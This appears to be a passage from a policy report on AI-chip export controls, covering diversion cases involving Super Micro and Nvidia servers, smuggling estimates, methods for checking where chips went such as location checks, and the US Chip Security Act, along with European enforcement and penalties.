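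The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is a limited obstacle to sharing watchlists. It protects people, not companies, so governments can exchange company names and registration numbers fairly freely. But front companies are easiest to recognise by the people behind them, and a list of nominee directors suspected of smuggling would contain very sensitive personal data. Governments would need a clear legal basis for sending such a list to the United States, limits on how long anyone could keep it, and a way for people to correct mistakes.

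A list that satisfied every intelligence service and court would probably be too slow, since someone can replace a shell company in an afternoon. If all 27 member states had to agree on each entry, most entries would be out of date by the time they were listed. If one government could add a name alone, the others would have to accept its mistakes and its politics. European officials have reason to worry about another government's politics. If they had relied on the Entity List for new names after October 2025, they would have received none for at least eight months because of a trade deal between Washington and Beijing.

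Warnings would be easier to share than a blacklist. Any participating government could enter a company's name, registration number and address, with a short reason that it was willing to disclose to the company. Only licensing and customs officials would see the entries. An entry would prompt the national authority to look at the buyer, but would not ban the sale. If necessary, the authority would tell the exporter to apply for a licence, and that decision would be open to appeal in the usual way. Entries would expire after a year unless the government renewed them, which would remove defunct shell companies and limit the harm to innocent companies.

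Officials would still have to find a legal basis for requiring the licence. For an unlisted chip going to a buyer outside the EU, they could use the catch-all rules if they had grounds to suspect one of the uses those rules cover. EU law gives them very little basis for requiring a licence for the H100 servers going to Prague. The Dutch authorities could warn the distributor about the buyer, and the distributor could refuse the order, but it would normally be free to sell under EU law.

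## How chips are diverted through third countries

Once the Prague company has its twenty H100 servers, somebody still has to get them to China, which normally means lying to a seller, an inspector or a customs officer. American and Taiwanese prosecutors have described such lies in detail since 2025. Much of what they describe is alleged in indictments and not yet proven, though defendants who plead guilty admit the offence without a trial.

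### From the seller to the final buyer

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how AI chips are usually sold. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. The rest buy through distributors, which mostly sell to resellers. There are only a few large distributors, but small resellers operate all over the world.

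After a resale, Nvidia and the server maker are responsible for what happens to the chips only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. They must look into red flags, but they rely mostly on what others in the supply chain tell them about a distant customer. A foreign reseller that sends the chips on to China breaks US law, but to punish it, the United States has to find the people involved and usually persuade another government to hand them over.

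The cases follow a common pattern:

| Stage | What somebody declares | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sale by the server maker or distributor | Who will use the servers | The real customer is in China |
| Export from the seller's country | Contents, recipient and destination | The destination is only a stop on the way, or the description hides the chips |
| Storage in the intermediary country | That the servers are still there | They have already left |
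| Shipment to China | Contents and recipient | The papers hide the chips or the buyer |

Some shipments require less deception than this. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the goods left with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so a customs officer checking the papers carefully would have found nothing wrong.

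The first false statement matters most because everyone later in the chain relies on it. If the server maker wrongly believes that a Thai company is the end user, the clerk who fills in its export papers will name that company in good faith.

### The main cases

| Case | Goods | Route | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, New York | At least $510 million of servers | United States, Taiwan, South-East Asia, China | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
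| Hao Global, Houston | About 7,000 H100s and H200s worth $160 million, including attempts | United States, Singapore, Hong Kong; later Canada | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s sent, according to the 2025 indictment; about $4 million in payments | Malaysia and Thailand | One guilty plea in the latest report |
| Technology executive, California | $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested by October 2026 |
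| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 B300 servers sent, 56 stopped | Indonesia; direct; Japan and Hong Kong | Nine people charged |

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, a Californian company that prosecutors have not charged. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the men had a South-East Asian company order the servers and claim to be the end user. Super Micro sent the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

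The South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for the total smuggled. The buyers were probably hurrying to get the servers out before 15 May, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for South-East Asia.

The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg story, relies on unnamed people who identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. They said Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was one of several final customers. US authorities had not publicly accused either company when the story appeared in May. Alibaba denied doing any business with OBON or Super Micro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. The Thai link is better supported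 than the Alibaba one because import records show that OBON's purchases of AI servers rose steeply in April and May 2025, while no comparable public record ties the servers to Alibaba.

Super Micro's compliance staff had been suspicious. They paused shipments in October 2024 and again briefly in April 2025, and in August 2025 they visited the buyer and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the servers they were shown were non-working copies, that the real ones were already in China, and that the smugglers later showed some of the copies to US government inspectors.

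Part of this is no longer only an allegation. EconoTimes reports that Sun signed a plea agreement on 12 November 2026, admitting four charges and agreeing to testify if asked. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty in April. His case is unresolved, and he is due in court in May 2027.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, and named Megaspeed as a customer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They say the group diverted servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that BIS had put on the Entity List two weeks earlier, and for Megaspeed's own customers. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes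 the US attorney as saying that these included customers "with ties to the Chinese military". Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies as a front, and one of them develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

This goes much further than BIS did in November, when it cited only a risk of diversion. But Shao is a fugitive, so a court may never hear the evidence against him. A tie to the military is also a vague description that could mean an army laboratory or a civilian cloud company with one military client.

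### A domestic sale in Texas

Alan Hao Hsu's case involves fewer chips, but more facts have been admitted. Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export goods worth at least $160 million, and over $50 million to pay for them came from China.

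The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court records. Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo. He first told the company that the end user was American, and for a later order he named an AI firm in Thailand. The real customers were a company in Shenzhen and a Hong Kong logistics firm. The first consignment, $10.8 million of circuit boards carrying H100s, went by ordinary courier to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. BIS agents stopped the next one in Atlanta in February 2025. Other members of the ring then allegedly used warehouses near New York to disguise the goods, until a tip led BIS to them that May.

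Lenovo, which nobody has accused of taking part, described its role as a "standard U.S. domestic sale". That was accurate. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so Hsu needed no licence to take delivery, which made the first step easy. The Tampa defendants bought chips through a supposed estate agency that, prosecutors say, never completed a property deal. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported on 8 December that one man had admitted export violations.

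Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have also bought advanced chips and then sold or leased them to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which summarises a CBS News investigation. Whether this was smuggling depends on who the final user was and which rules applied at the time.

### The Taiwanese case

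In May 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, were investigating three people for allegedly using forged documents to export Super Micro servers, according to ABC News' *Taiwan prosecutors investigate 3 people over Nvidia chip smuggling to China* (2026). By 24 August, they had charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro.

The servers contained Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the B200. PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the prosecutors' count of the 74 that arrived: 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight took an unusual route through Japan and then Hong Kong. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan for this purpose.

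The prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and asked for the maximum sentence of five years. According to the prosecutors' document, staff must visit any customer who orders more than eight such servers. If the allegation is true, the control failed because the person applying it was part of the scheme, and better forms would not have helped. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

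### How many chips reach China this way

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relied on scattered public reports. Epoch AI's newer median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Epoch's covers several years and counts a chip faster than the H100 as more than one.

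The court cases account for a small part of Epoch AI's figure. Hao Global agreed to pay about $23,000 per chip, and ByteDance's planned installation in Malaysia would cost about $30,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, the $510 million of Super Micro servers would equal 17,000 to 22,000 H100s, and the California case would add 10,000 to 13,000. The other three cases bring the total to roughly 35,000 to 45,000. Even if all $2.5 billion of servers went to China, the total would be about 130,000, less than half of Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000.

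Most of the estimated smuggling therefore does not appear in these prosecutions. This is expected of a crime that people try to hide, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on how much undetected smuggling the estimators assume. If American investigators catch a quarter of all the smuggling, the true amount would be well below the median estimate.

For scale, Nvidia reportedly sold about a million H20s to China legally in 2024. By total processing performance, they equal about 150,000 H100s, although the H20 is better at running trained models than this measure suggests. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip was then about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s.

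Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling averages about 220,000 a year over three years, more than either of the other sources. Its low estimate is less than 100,000 a year, which would make smuggling the smallest of the three. It is unclear from the evidence which estimate is right. On either estimate, smuggling adds substantially to China's supply and brings in chips that China cannot yet make.

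### Nvidia's account

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, however, he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

Nvidia now argues that it is not to blame for smuggling and could not stop it alone. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. This claim is narrow because "knowledge" under the EAR covers more than actual belief, so a company could be liable even if it sincerely believed its customers were not diverting chips.

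Huang also testified that diversion probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". This fits the American cases quite well. Hsu bought from Lenovo, and in the New York case the chips allegedly passed from a server maker to front companies before they reached Megaspeed. It fits some other evidence badly:

- Nvidia itself sold chips to Megaspeed, as Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, notes. According to Oreskovic, Nvidia later put the company on a do-not-ship list, yet Huang's written statement says he did not believe that it was diverting chips.
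- In the Taiwanese case, the alleged key figure worked for Nvidia.
- Two official Nvidia partners in Singapore have drawn government scrutiny over alleged trade violations, The Star reports, and the Chinese parent of a third told authorities in Beijing that it had bought Super Micro servers with banned chips.

This evidence suggests that some of the warning signs were only one step away from Nvidia. It does not prove that Nvidia's management knew about diversion, and the Justice Department has not accused the company of taking part.

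An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China in early 2026 that trying to build data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Smuggled chips come without support or repairs, and a large cluster needs both. But an unnamed US official told Reuters at about the same time that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which China could not buy legally. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, accepted that smuggling rings like Hsu's could not supply the largest clusters, but pointed out that military users and research institutes generally run simulations on smaller ones. The 7,000 chips that Hsu agreed to buy would make a system more than four times as fast as BIS's threshold for a supercomputer.

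The spokesperson also said that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its armed forces. This may well be true, since an army can do a lot with 200,000 Huawei processors, but military buyers might still accept better chips if offered them.

### Why the hubs matter and what their own laws require

Smugglers benefit from routing chips through countries where a large order looks normal. Singapore and Malaysia have many data centres, so an order for 500 servers there raises few questions. Many companies also handle their billing in Singapore. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed there but said shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. A Singapore address on an invoice therefore gives little indication of where the chips went.

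Until November 2026, these countries also had a legal advantage, since most buyers there needed no US licence. The Star reports that Washington had planned or considered controls on Thailand three times without imposing them. The new US licence requirement covers sales within the five countries as well as shipments to them, according to Morrison Foerster.

The hubs' own laws differ a good deal, and none simply copies the American rules:

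| Place | Its own controls | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permits for listed strategic goods, plus a catch-all | Since July 2025, a permit and 30 days' notice to export, tranship or move American AI chips through the country; US licence requirement from November 2026 |
| Singapore | Permits for listed strategic goods; a catch-all for weapons of mass destruction; no general duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls | Fraud charges against three men in February 2025; US licence requirement from November 2026 |
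| United Arab Emirates | Permits for listed dual-use goods | Already needed US licences; in November 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 of the newest Nvidia chips for the state-backed company G42 |
| Hong Kong | Licences to import or export listed strategic goods, and for some in transit | US law already treated it as part of China; new Entity List addresses in October 2025 |

A hub can prosecute some diversion cases without an American-style law, as Singapore did in February 2025. Prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the goods would end up. The servers, worth about $390 million, went on to Malaysia. The alleged crime was lying to the suppliers, which is illegal whatever the goods are. This approach works when a buyer signs a false statement in Singapore, but not when the buyer truthfully says that it is a reseller and the lie comes later, in another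 country.

Malaysia's permit goes further because it applies to the movement of the chips. But an exporter who hides the contents of a shipment will not apply for a permit, and Malaysian officials would have to open the boxes to find the chips.

These governments have had mixed incentives to act. Data centres bring investment, and a country that checks every shipment may lose business to its neighbour. In its November rule, BIS tried to change these incentives by warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the rule. The threat may persuade governments that want more chips, but they may also resent it, and BIS needs their customs officers to cooperate.

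The new requirement exempts American-owned buyers, yet two of the companies in the court cases, Hao Global and the Tampa estate agency, were American.

### The evidence on Europe

None of the routes described above passes through Europe. This is weak evidence that smugglers avoid Europe, because American agents investigate mainly where they can seize goods and arrest people, and most of these cases began with a purchase in the United States.

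European law also made such cases hard to bring. Every shipment in Hsu's case took place before the EU listed the H100 in November 2025. If he had made the same shipments from the Netherlands, Dutch prosecutors could perhaps have charged him with forgery or fraud, but not with an ordinary export offence. Even under the 2025 text, the A100s in the Tampa case would not have needed an EU licence.

European courts can convict people for diversion when the law clearly forbids the sale. In July 2024, a court in Stuttgart sentenced a businessman to almost seven years in prison for supplying electronic parts for Russian military drones, partly through third countries. But German customs investigators have prioritized sanctions on Russia for years, while AI chips have been on the EU list for only one year.

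There are also reasons to think little smuggling went through Europe. A smuggler who could get servers delivered to Malaysia without an American licence had no need to route them through Rotterdam. After November 2025, that detour would also have required a Dutch licence.

The American rule of November 2026 weakens this argument because Malaysia has lost its advantage over the EU. A European-owned company in Prague can normally still buy H100s without a US licence. To send the servers on to Hong Kong, it would have to get a Czech licence or deceive Czech customs. A determined smuggler would try deception, and Czech officers have far less experience with AI servers than officers in Singapore. Because the H100 is now on Annex I, a false export declaration for one can at least lead to prosecution in Europe. Cases over the next two years will therefore show Europe's role better than any count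 from before the listing.

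## Checking where chips went and punishing diversion

A shipment's papers can be in order when it leaves even if the servers are later diverted, so someone has to check the servers after they arrive. BIS does this for a small share of US exports, but the EU Dual-Use Regulation doesn't require member states to do it.

### Ten ways to check a buyer

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could be using within about a year. In each, the exporter or the chips' owner supplies evidence, and the checker compares it with a record or measurement from another source.

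| Method | What the exporter or owner supplies | What the checker compares it with | What it can catch | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | Invoices, transport papers and warehouse records for a sample of chips | The licence, export filings and the carrier's tracking data | Direct sales to forbidden buyers; goods that never arrived | Forged papers |
| Site inspection | Access, an inventory and a floor plan | Serial numbers and quantities reported to BIS | Missing servers | Dummy servers with copied labels |
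| Fixed cameras | A live video feed | The inventory | Servers that leave later | AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough | Staff who carry a camera where the auditor tells them | The inventory and export papers | Missing servers | A staged room or AI-generated video |
| Random return request | One named chip, within a day or two | A register of serial numbers | Chips that have left the country | Replicas or swapped serial numbers |
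| Timing signals | Signed replies from the chip | The time the replies take | Chips running too far away | Stolen keys or hacked servers |
| Customer check | Owners, directors and intended use | Government lists and company registers | Buyers with links to listed companies | Nominee owners |
| Audit of customer checks | The exporter's customer files | Shipment records | Exporters that skip the checks | Leaving out a customer |
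| Line-of-business check | The buyer's declared use | Company accounts and registers | A small laboratory ordering a huge cluster | A front company with a plausible business |
| Cloud usage audit | Allocation logs and bills | Total chip-hours billed | Customers who rent more than the law allows | Splitting the work between providers |

Several of these methods need a record of how many chips a buyer still has, which BIS lacks because the EAR's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. BIS's licence files show only how many chips a buyer was allowed to receive. For most sales to Malaysia before November 2026, there was no licence file either, so an inspector could have counted 160 chips in a data centre there without knowing whether there should have been 160 or 1,600.

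Avellar and Grunewald rate site inspections as highly effective, meaning difficult to evade even for a well-funded buyer. The Super Micro case suggests that this rating is generous, since US government inspectors were allegedly shown dummy servers. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company name its representatives in advance and that inspectors check their credentials against that list on arrival, look for tampering on the labels and confirm that the equipment works. Inspectors could get stronger evidence than a label provides by having a running chip identify itself with the secret key stored inside it.

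Random return requests would let BIS check chips without a visit. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If the Prague company had moved all 160 of its chips to China, a single request might expose it. If a larger buyer had moved a tenth of its chips, 22 random requests would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9²² = 0.90).

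The owner would lose little by cooperating, because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring the chip back in a suitcase and hand it to a courier in Malaysia before the deadline. A deadline of a few hours would prevent this, but some honest owners would miss it too.

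The November 2026 rule on remote access has made the cloud audit more useful than when the paper came out. Avellar and Grunewald would calculate a customer's total use by multiplying the chip's peak speed by the share of that speed actually used, the number of seconds and the number of chips. The new rule instead limits how much computing power Chinese customers can have at one time. An auditor would therefore need logs showing how many chips those customers had on the busiest day, not just a total for the quarter.

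### Whether weak checks add up

Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or owner, who could falsify the material. But they argue that each check adds some expense and trouble for a smuggler, and that these compound when BIS combines several checks. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) defends a similar standard for checks built into chips, arguing that they should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because nobody can make them impossible to defeat.

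The argument holds only if the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checks has a 50 percent chance of exposing a missing shipment. If they are independent, together they will expose it 87.5 percent of the time. But if all three rely on the same serial numbers, one set of copied labels may defeat them all, and the chance stays at 50 percent. The document check, the inspection and the video walkthrough share this weakness. Adding a return request or a timing signal would help much more than a second video inspection, because the smuggler would need the real chip or its key to pass.

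Inspections also tend to cover only declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited declared facilities in Iraq in the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme. A chip buyer could likewise show inspectors a compliant data centre while ordering chips for China through another company.

### What a timing signal proves

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip because its signals are fairly easy to fake and often do not get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The usual alternative is for a "landmark" server at a known place to send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with its secret key.

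No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow answer proves much less. An answer that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres of the landmark. The chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be across the street on a bad connection. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the result a location "alibi" and notes that networks often give test messages low priority or send them by indirect routes, which makes the possible area larger than it needs to be.

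A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald list fast private cables as a way to cheat. This would work against a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds to draw a smaller circle around the chip's possible locations, because a private line would make a distant chip look close. Using the speed of light as the limit prevents this but makes the circles larger, and a 300-kilometre circle around Hanoi includes part of southern China. Several landmarks near the border would narrow down the chip's location.

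The chip's key is a more serious weakness. If someone extracts it, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can answer the location check while the chip is being used in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying a chip by small differences in its hardware instead of by a key.

Timing also cannot locate a chip that does not respond. Hao Global's first consignment went by courier to Hong Kong, and those chips would not have responded to any landmark on the way. Regulators would need a register of chips that should be responding, and someone would then have to find out whether an unresponsive chip was broken, on an isolated network or diverted to China. The signal also does not show who is using a chip, so a data centre in Kuala Lumpur that rented all its chips to the Chinese army would pass every test.

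The method is cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study, estimated that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. For a million chips, the top of that range works out to $12.50 per chip a year.

Estimates of the time it would take have fallen from two to four years, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), to about one year in the newer paper. Recent events favour the shorter estimate. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside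 the United States. The announcement doesn't mention resellers or small companies like the one in Prague, which are more likely to smuggle chips.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The approved version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or move within a foreign country.

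Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and timing signals as options. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections, unlike random ones, would give a smuggler time to prepare. This is a good objection, and the Commerce Department could address it in its own rules if the bill passes.

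The bill is close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Scott's approval was the last one the plan needed. The House text of 8 December included all three, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) says the defence bill takes language from the earlier bills, so the final wording may differ from the March version.

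The industry's main objections have been about feasibility, security and trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately, though not in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Alphabet, Google's parent, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. Nvidia's November announcement makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible, though nobody has tested it at scale against determined smugglers.

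Critics object on security grounds that any new channel into a chip gives hackers something to attack. Supporters reply that the checks would use functions the chips already have for proving their identity, and would have no access to the customer's data. That reply is reasonable if the update that adds the checks is well written, but any update can contain mistakes.

Critics also fear a "kill switch" that could turn chips off remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that the bill explicitly forbids this. But the passage it quotes says only that the law "may not be construed as requiring" mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, which does not ban them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, however, reads an earlier draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process.

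Foster's plans strengthen the worry. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, requiring an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. That would be very close to a kill switch, and foreign customers can reasonably wonder whether tracking is the first step towards it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. European buyers may be less hostile than China, but they would still be installing a function that Washington had ordered.

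The privacy dispute is mostly about company data, since a server's location is seldom personal data. A list of a firm's chip locations would show competitors how much capacity it has. The Action Fund says that under the bill, companies would keep the data and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about a customer's work than the chip's location does. The bill allows audits or certificates for isolated networks that cannot answer a signal.

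### How much BIS can check

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025 to handle licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of dual-use good. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 financial year. Applied Materials' penalty alone was larger than that, but BIS doesn't keep the fines it imposes. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap and also blame the agency's outdated technology.

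About a dozen BIS officers work abroad, checking buyers from posts such as Frankfurt, Dubai, Singapore and Beijing. In 2024, a single officer was responsible for South-East Asia and Australasia, the region most known smuggling routes pass through. BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, fewer than the number of shipments one large reseller could handle. Those checks covered goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts, and BIS received nearly 40,000 licence applications that year.

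Private auditors could take over some of the work, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. If the exporter chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and repeating a few of their inspections.

In China, checks are limited by access as well as money. American officers must ask China's Commerce Ministry to arrange each visit to a data centre, and the ministry sends its own officials along, so the buyer has plenty of notice. A 2023 review by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority put the average at about 55 checks a year, compared with roughly 4,000 licences.

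In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to discourage governments from delaying checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move the buyer to the Entity List. China became more cooperative. But the threat depends on BIS being free to list Chinese companies, and the trade truce halted those listings for months after October 2025.

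Private auditors would also have trouble in China. Chinese police raided the Beijing office of the American due-diligence firm Mintz Group in 2023 and detained five employees. Chinese law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. These obstacles matter more now that BIS has begun to consider sales of H200s to China, because its conditions on remote users and military customers will have little effect if nobody can check compliance.

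### Who investigates in Europe

In the Netherlands, an office within the customs service handles licence applications, and the Foreign Ministry sets the policy. Customs officers inspect shipments, a specialised customs team and the fiscal investigation service (FIOD) investigate suspected crimes, and the public prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. In Germany, the export office, BAFA, handles licensing, and the customs service's criminal branch handles investigations. The European Public Prosecutor's Office cannot take over a cross-border diversion case, because its job is to prosecute crimes against the EU budget.

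If the Prague company bought its servers from Rotterdam and flew them from Frankfurt to Hong Kong, the invoices would be in the Netherlands, the company's bank records in the Czech Republic and the export declaration in Germany. Investigators in the three countries could exchange evidence under EU law and form a joint team. But somebody has to notice the crime first, and the sale from Rotterdam to Prague was probably lawful.

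European statistics say little about how often this happens. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) repeats the totals for 2024, €77.6 billion of authorised trade and 487 denials, and adds that authorised trade was up from €71 billion the year before. China was the largest destination, with 25 percent of the value under individual and general authorisations, ahead of the United States with 21 percent. (China's 36 percent share, from the Commission's full report, covers only individual licences.)

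The 487 denials average 18 per member state, but this may understate how many sales officials stopped, because it leaves out sales that exporters dropped after a warning. Suppose officials in two countries each face ten exporters with unacceptable customers. In one country, all ten exporters apply and are refused. In the other, officials warn the exporters in advance, eight drop their sales, and two apply and are refused. Both countries have stopped ten sales, but the second reports only two denials.

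Denial counts also leave out the people the controls are mainly meant to stop. A smuggler who never applies for a licence is not counted, and exports by one who gets a licence with a false end-user statement are recorded as authorised trade. The 2024 figures are even less useful for AI chips, since the EU did not list the H100 until November 2025. It would be better to visit a random sample of licensed buyers and publish the share whose goods had disappeared. The Commission's figures include no such measure.

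### What the 2024 directive covers

Directive 2024/1226 requires member states to treat serious breaches of EU sanctions as crimes. It is particularly strict about dual-use goods. Exporting one listed in Annex I in breach of sanctions must carry a maximum sentence of at least five years, and serious negligence is enough for a conviction. For companies, the maximum fine must be at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Member states had until May 2025 to put the directive into national law, and Denmark is not bound by it.

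The directive applies only if the sale breaks EU sanctions. It covers an unlicensed shipment of H100s to Russia, but the same shipment to an ordinary company in Shanghai breaks only the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which leaves penalties to each member state. The 1989 declaration on arms sales to China does not count as a sanction under the directive, which includes only measures that the EU adopted under particular treaty articles.

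### Penalties and profits

| Country | Maximum prison term for an unlicensed export | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 years | Civil: twice the value of the transaction, or about $374,000 if that is more. Criminal: $1 million per violation |
| Germany | Normally 5 years; 15 for professional or gang smuggling | €10 million for a company, plus its gains from the crime |
| France | 5 years; 10 for organised gangs | Three times the value of the goods; more for organised gangs |
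| Netherlands | 6 years | Just over €1 million, or 10 percent of a company's annual turnover |

These are maximums for deliberate offences, and courts usually impose less. They can be compared with the profit on the Prague company's twenty servers, which contain 160 H100s. The chips would cost about $3.7 million at the roughly $23,000 each that Hao Global agreed to pay. The Action Fund values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $36,000 to $50,000 each. At those values, the gross profit would be between $2 million and $4.3 million.

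Both prices are rough, because the first comes from one case and the second from an estimate. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* offers some support for the lower end. It mentions a case of 600 chips worth $170 million, which is far too much for single chips, but if the 600 were eight-chip servers, the price was about $35,000 per chip.

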